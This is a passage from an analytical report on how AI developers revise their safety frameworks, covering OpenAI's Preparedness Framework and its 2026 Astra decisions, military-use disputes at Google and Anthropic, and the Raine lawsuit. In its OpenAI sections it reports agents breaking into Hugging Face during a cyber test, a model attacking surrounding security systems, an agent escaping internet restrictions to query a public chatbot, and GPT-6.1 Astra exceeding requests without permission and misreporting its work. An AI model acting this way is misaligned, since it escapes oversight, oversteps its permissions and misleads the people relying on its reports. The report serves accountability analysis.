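A change was material if it altered any of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, how much it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section wasn't. Dropping an item from a list introduced with "including" counted, because the list defined what the company had promised to cover, but dropping an item introduced with "for example" didn't. Zhu counted an edit as a weakening if it tightened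 a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta met this test by stating in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence", which gives the subject but not the direction, so Zhu coded it as partially announced. A change counts as silent if the company doesn't identify even the group of commitments it belongs to.

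The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader of the company's account would miss. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that are partially announced, then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

For example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The old version contained 41 commitments. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 2 strengthened one and 10 added something new. From OpenAI's twelve-item changelog, a reader could learn about 18 of the changes, could tell that something had happened in the area of another 14, and could learn nothing about the other 10. The strict rate counts both of the last two groups as unannounced, which gives (10 + 14) / 42, or 57 per cent. The lenient rate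 counts only the last group, which gives 10 / 42, or 24 per cent.

### What the count showed

Companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) counted as silent under the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) under the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
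|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
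| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The percentages depend partly on how finely one divides the text, because splitting a commitment into three can turn one unannounced change into three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

Longer announcements don't seem to cover much more of what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 used more than 14,000 words and still left 67 per cent of the changes unannounced on the strict reading. Google DeepMind left a smaller share unannounced in April 2026 with a list of six items and 358 words. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share unannounced, though eight is a small sample.

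A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found that it marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, someone who read only Anthropic's prose summaries would have missed two of them. A redline still leaves the reader to work out which edits matter. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent before that date and 67 per cent after it, but three revisions before and five after are too few to judge the law's effect.

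Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The rule about mixed edits inflates this share slightly, and without those edits it is 70 per cent. Companies also added 173 commitments, which these percentages exclude. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made ten changes that strengthened commitments and six that weakened them.

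Companies were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that companies left out of their accounts altogether, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Most of the gap comes from changes where the company named the subject without giving the direction, as Microsoft did. This happened with 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer intent from these figures. The employees who write a changelog may simply be keen to talk about the new things they built.

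The distinction between announced and partially announced changes is also the least reliable part of the coding. Anthropic's model Claude assisted with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, including on Anthropic's own documents. No human coded independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 per cent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that readers of company accounts miss the substance of most changes is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less certain that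 companies are quieter about changes that make them look bad. Zhu has published the passages and the coding, so companies can identify any passage they think was misread.

### Edits that readers could easily miss

Google DeepMind's old threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. The "2x" was only an example, but without the baseline years nobody outside the company can work out when it has crossed the threshold. In the same sentence, Google DeepMind also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research in this way to one that "has been used" to do so. This may matter more, because the company can now wait until the acceleration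 has happened.

Anthropic openly gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, but it had already removed part of it in October 2024, when hardly anyone noticed. The earlier edit replaced the original wording with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if Anthropic couldn't put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this edit in Anthropic's changelog. A narrower promise to pause training over security remained until version 3.0.

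In Version 3.0, Anthropic also made changes that it didn't mention when announcing the revision. It removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also took its plans for security audits out of the policy, and the nearest equivalent is now a more general passage in a separate compliance document.

In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that had the same version number. The old text covered models that "match or" exceed the capabilities of the leading ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the leaders.

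Readers of xAI's framework have had to find every change themselves. Zhu counted 88 material changes in its four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026. In August 2025, xAI weakened a commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards. In June 2026, it dropped a rule that it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was not demanding, but an outsider could have checked it. xAI says it now applies risk acceptance criteria with "a margin of security" instead, which nobody can check without asking xAI.

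Since xAI published no accounts, Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for it, and the headline figures leave it out. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 per cent.

### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had been in force for sixteen months, with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. The company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

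A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework would therefore give someone like Ruth little help in court.

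OpenAI said it rewrote its framework because models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards, and because more frequent releases called for automated tests. It also announced that it would stop tracking persuasion, the risk that a model might manipulate what people believe. It argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address the risk through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

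OpenAI's new tests for which risks it tracks require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that such a framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. A model that slowly shifted the opinions of millions of people might do enormous damage without meeting those tests.

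OpenAI's most contested addition was a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that adjusting won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already done so, whereas it had previously said it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk". The clause divided experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing its policy at all.

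The conditions are better than nothing, particularly the duty to admit the change publicly. However, staying "more protective" than a rival with no safeguards is easy, and OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has gone up. Anthropic had given itself a similar exception in 2024, and Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it weigh its risk against competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure themselves against one another this way, they could weaken their standards together.

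In its changelog, OpenAI described the rival clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and to keep up "responsible safeguards" if another company released a dangerous system. Zhu coded this change as announced, which seems generous because someone who read only the changelog could easily miss that OpenAI might loosen its own requirements.

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation is odd, because one of them had marked the limit for release. OpenAI had a better argument available, because it now called its previous method of judging safeguards flawed. That method reran the capability tests on the protected model, but a model that refuses the test questions may still help somebody who gets around the refusals. It therefore makes sense to assess each safeguard separately.

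OpenAI left some edits out of the changelog. In the beta version, it had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases so that others could test them more deeply. In version 2, it says it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing. This change matters for accountability because it affects who can examine the models. OpenAI also added a footnote stating that smaller or adapted versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

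*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, which rates developers' safety practices, praises the new framework's more sensible structure and its attention to models misbehaving inside the company. The critique's main complaint is that OpenAI rarely states how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework isn't "much of a commitment". The decisions of 2026 partly support this complaint.

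### What OpenAI did in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complied with Californian and European law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to that incident, early evidence about a new model called Astra, and rapid progress in the company's research.

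The evidence about Astra directly triggered OpenAI's safety framework. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. By 18 August, OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, which it estimated added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

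On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. In expert-led tests, the model, Astra, had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

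Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is arguable. On 7 August it stopped only some of the work on Astra. But it hadn't yet found that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it had described the safeguards it considered good enough, so a complete halt was never clearly required. OpenAI decides when a model has crossed the threshold, and therefore when its duty to halt begins.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it evidently did not do so in time. On 18 August it said it needed an approach beyond the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document. Zhu's collection, assembled in September, has nothing later than version 2. OpenAI set out its safeguards for a Critical model in blog posts instead.

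Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the test results OpenAI published. In jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it has never said what refusal rate would be sufficient, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra met the requirement.

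It is also unclear who was running the process. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, disbanding the team wouldn't by itself breach the framework, because the framework gives the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group.

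Still, OpenAI slowed down, at what it called great cost, while its competitors carried on. Axios noted that the companies had reversed roles, since Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Like Anthropic's later six-week delay, OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a leading company can stop briefly on its own. The pause would be more reassuring if it hadn't been at least partly a response to a break-in that had already happened.

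OpenAI's next decision is harder to connect to the framework. On 28 September CBS News reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for, without permission, and was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had and hadn't done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services when that could be risky. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model in later versions of GPT-6.

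Neither report gives the Preparedness Framework as the reason for the decision, though the framework could have supported it. OpenAI lists deception there as evidence that a model is misaligned, and a model with Astra's cyber skills would need safeguards against misalignment. But misleading a user about an unfinished task is far less serious than killing thousands of people. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, which sounds like a broader internal standard.

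A week earlier, OpenAI had halted training on its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company said the two cases were separate. Both decisions look cautious, and holding back a nearly finished product must have been expensive. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so it could lower that standard for a later model without changing its framework.

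## Military use at Google and Anthropic

An AI company that sells to a military has a customer with the powers of a government. Google dropped an ethical limit on military work in February 2025 and later won more of it. A year after Google's change, Anthropic refused to drop two limits, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved to exclude it from military contracting. If a military unlawfully kills someone with the help of AI, the victim's family is unlikely to get compensation from either company.

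### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

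Under the principles, Google would not build weapons, anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

The pledge was narrower than many people remember. The words "principal purpose" left room for software that helps soldiers without being a weapon, and a lawyer could have argued that analysing drone footage complied. Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

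On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its whole list of work it would refuse. According to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), it now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old list also mentioned international law and human rights, but as grounds for refusing work. An outsider would find it much harder to show that Google's oversight wasn't "appropriate" than to argue that it had built a weapon.

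Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead, with like-minded companies and governments working together. That is a reasonable case for helping democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped its surveillance promise. The promise ruled out only surveillance that breaks international norms, so a government that respects human rights shouldn't need a supplier to drop it.

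The blog post also didn't mention the deleted promises, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). Zhu studied safety frameworks rather than ethical principles, but this deletion would probably count as silent under Zhu's test.

*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. Human Rights Watch warned that AI can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions. The Pentagon had lost a supplier because of the 2018 protest, but these objections had no visible effect. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini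 as the first model.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work when its dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two military uses that mattered to the later dispute: lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI controls weapons without a human deciding to fire, and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those restrictions were in place.

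In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

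Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

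Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

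### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's statement. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract, however, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban the weapons.

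OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In early March, after heavy criticism, it added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Department agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract.

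Lin quotes a staff memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, and his own company's safeguards had a serious weakness. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on military customers were purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Department was asking Claude to do. OpenAI's technical controls might therefore catch misuse that Anthropic wouldn't know about. But Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was firmer as written, because it didn't depend on Department policy.

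### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 measure on military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
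| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The judges upheld the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, 2–1 |

Lin thought the government's evidence was thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government stopped pressing the point and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that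 this was unlawful retaliation for speech, and that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing first. She accepted, as she had in her preliminary order in March (Lin, 2026), that the Department could choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but didn't think it had caused the exclusion. In the passage published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had still given it a $200 million contract. The Department acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

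The majority also held that Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Department would eventually need those versions, so it didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't access the old ones.

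Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. In her view, it doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

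Katsas argues persuasively that the contract prompted the Department to exclude Anthropic, whose speeches it had tolerated for years. But his reading of the statute is too broad. Every developer shapes its models in training, and almost every developer teaches them to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning would let the Department exclude any of them. In practice, it would probably exclude only a company that refused its demands.

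On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

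For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Department work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even so, Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Other developers have probably noticed that Google gave up its limit without a comparable loss.

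### Who should draw the line

The main argument for leaving the decision to governments is democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and the use of force, whereas Anthropic's board is unelected. Officers already have to obey the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians. They also need to know that their tools will work, and Katsas took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation.

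Michael gave two examples of what he feared. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Department could call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. That would be absurd in the middle of a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The second example is weaker because Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

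A supplier may know of faults in its product that the buyer doesn't, and a sensible army heeds warnings about them. Amodei's point about autonomous weapons was a warning of this kind. His point about surveillance was more political, because he was asking for a limit stricter than the law, but it was a good one. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and could use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of millions of lives. "All lawful uses" therefore permits much that many Americans would assume is illegal.

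Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that developers can't keep their safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

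The government's best argument justifies buying from another company, but not telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and neither court doubted that he could use them. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend because it covers only work for the Department.

A supplier's refusal doesn't protect the public much if a rival signs the same evening. A company can also reverse its policy, as Google did. If Americans want a person to approve every lethal strike, or want to stop the government from tracking them with purchased data, Congress would have to pass a law. That law would bind the Department whichever supplier it used.

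### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Suppose an American military unit abroad uses an AI system to suggest targets. A contractor built the system on a developer's general-purpose model. The model wrongly identifies a family's house as a weapons store, an officer approves the strike after reviewing it for a few seconds, and the missile kills the whole family except a daughter who was at school.

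The officer and the commander are the obvious people to hold responsible. The law of armed conflict requires them to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Someone who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime. A commander can also be guilty if he failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew about or, under many versions of the rule, should have known about. But an honest mistake, even a careless one, is usually not a crime. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. An officer who relied on a system that the Pentagon had tested and approved would have an even better excuse.

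The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break the law, but usually another state has to bring the claim. The daughter can't simply sue the United States, because of state immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only if it consents. Congress consented to many injury claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it excluded claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. She would probably do no better in her own country's courts. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that Germany was immune in Italian courts even for atrocities its forces committed in the Second World War. The US military sometimes makes voluntary condolence payments.

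That leaves the contractor and the developer, which have no such immunity of their own. They do have the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards and wouldn't open under water. The Court ruled that the maker of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a defective design if it can show three things:

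1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment.
2. The equipment met those specifications.
3. The maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The contractor that built the targeting system might well qualify for the defence. The developer would have more trouble meeting the first condition, because it trained a general-purpose model that the Department tested but did not design. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of a government that orders a stock helicopter by model number. The defence doesn't apply in that case because the government hasn't chosen which way the hatch opens.

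The third condition favours developers that disclose how their models fail. Amodei told the Department in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If the Department had used Claude for them anyway, Anthropic could produce those emails as proof of its warning. A developer that removes its limits and says nothing about how its model fails has no such proof, and it can lose the defence because it concealed those failures.

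Even without this defence, the developer could probably rely on the fact that the killing happened in combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's computerised air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force in combat, even if they are civilians attacked by mistake. Some families eventually received money because Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States settled in 1996 without admitting liability.

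Contractors can lose this protection if their own employees do something the military didn't authorise. In 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. That case is very different from one where a company supplies a model and the military uses it as intended.

Prosecutors could in theory charge a developer's executives with helping to commit a war crime, but in most legal systems they would at least have to prove knowledge. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, because it found that he knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. An AI executive who can't see the military's prompts will rarely have comparable knowledge. Companies therefore have a legal reason not to monitor their military customers too closely.

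Suppose the developer was Google, and the daughter's lawyer discovers the 2018 pledge. The lawyer may be right that Google would never have supplied a model for targeting under its old principles, but withdrawing the pledge doesn't by itself give the daughter a claim, just as Halden's deletion didn't give Ruth one. Google hadn't contracted with anyone to keep the pledge, selling AI to the military is legal, and the daughter's family hadn't relied on the pledge when the missile hit. She would also struggle to prove causation, since the Department could have bought a similar model elsewhere.

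As in Ruth's case, the pledge could still be evidence that the company knew about the danger. But Ruth's case can reach a jury, and the daughter's would probably end before a jury saw any evidence.

The daughter would be little better off if the developer were Anthropic and the Department had broken one of the two limits. If Anthropic found out, it could complain that the Department had breached their contract. But the daughter wasn't a party to that contract, and a court would be unlikely to find that the two sides had meant to give her a right to enforce it.

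## The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's rules on self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

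Unlike the daughter in the air-strike example, the Raines have a realistic chance of putting a company's abandoned rule before a jury. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. According to their lawyers, the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME*.

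### The rules and the dates

The figures below for Adam's use of ChatGPT are allegations from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC. OpenAI has the full records and could correct the figures.

| Published rules | What OpenAI told ChatGPT to do | Adam's use, as his parents allege |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | He had not started using ChatGPT |
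| From 8 May 2024 | Never encourage or enable self-harm; let users feel heard, and point them to support and crisis services; don't change or quit the conversation | He started in September 2024. In December he spent less than an hour a day on it, and OpenAI's systems flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm |
| From 12 February 2025 | Never encourage or enable self-harm; always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger; "never change or quit the conversation" | By March he spent nearly four hours a day on it. By April he had more than 300 chats a day, and the systems flagged over 20 messages a week |

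The family's lawyers describe the 2022 rule as an absolute ban on discussing suicide, but the text they reproduce covers only requests for "inappropriate content". Fortune (2023) described it the same way when the guidelines became public. A teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless wasn't asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the rule didn't clearly require ChatGPT to refuse him. It probably did require a refusal when somebody asked about suicide methods, and those exchanges matter most in this case.

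In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024). The Raines say that this eliminated the refusal rule and that OpenAI banned encouraging self-harm "only after" telling ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. In the published document, the ban comes first, among the rules, which users can't override. The instruction to stay comes later, among the defaults, which users can override. OpenAI reminded readers of the ban beside that default, and also included an example of refusing to give advice on suicide. The family's lawyers themselves write elsewhere in the complaint that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests".

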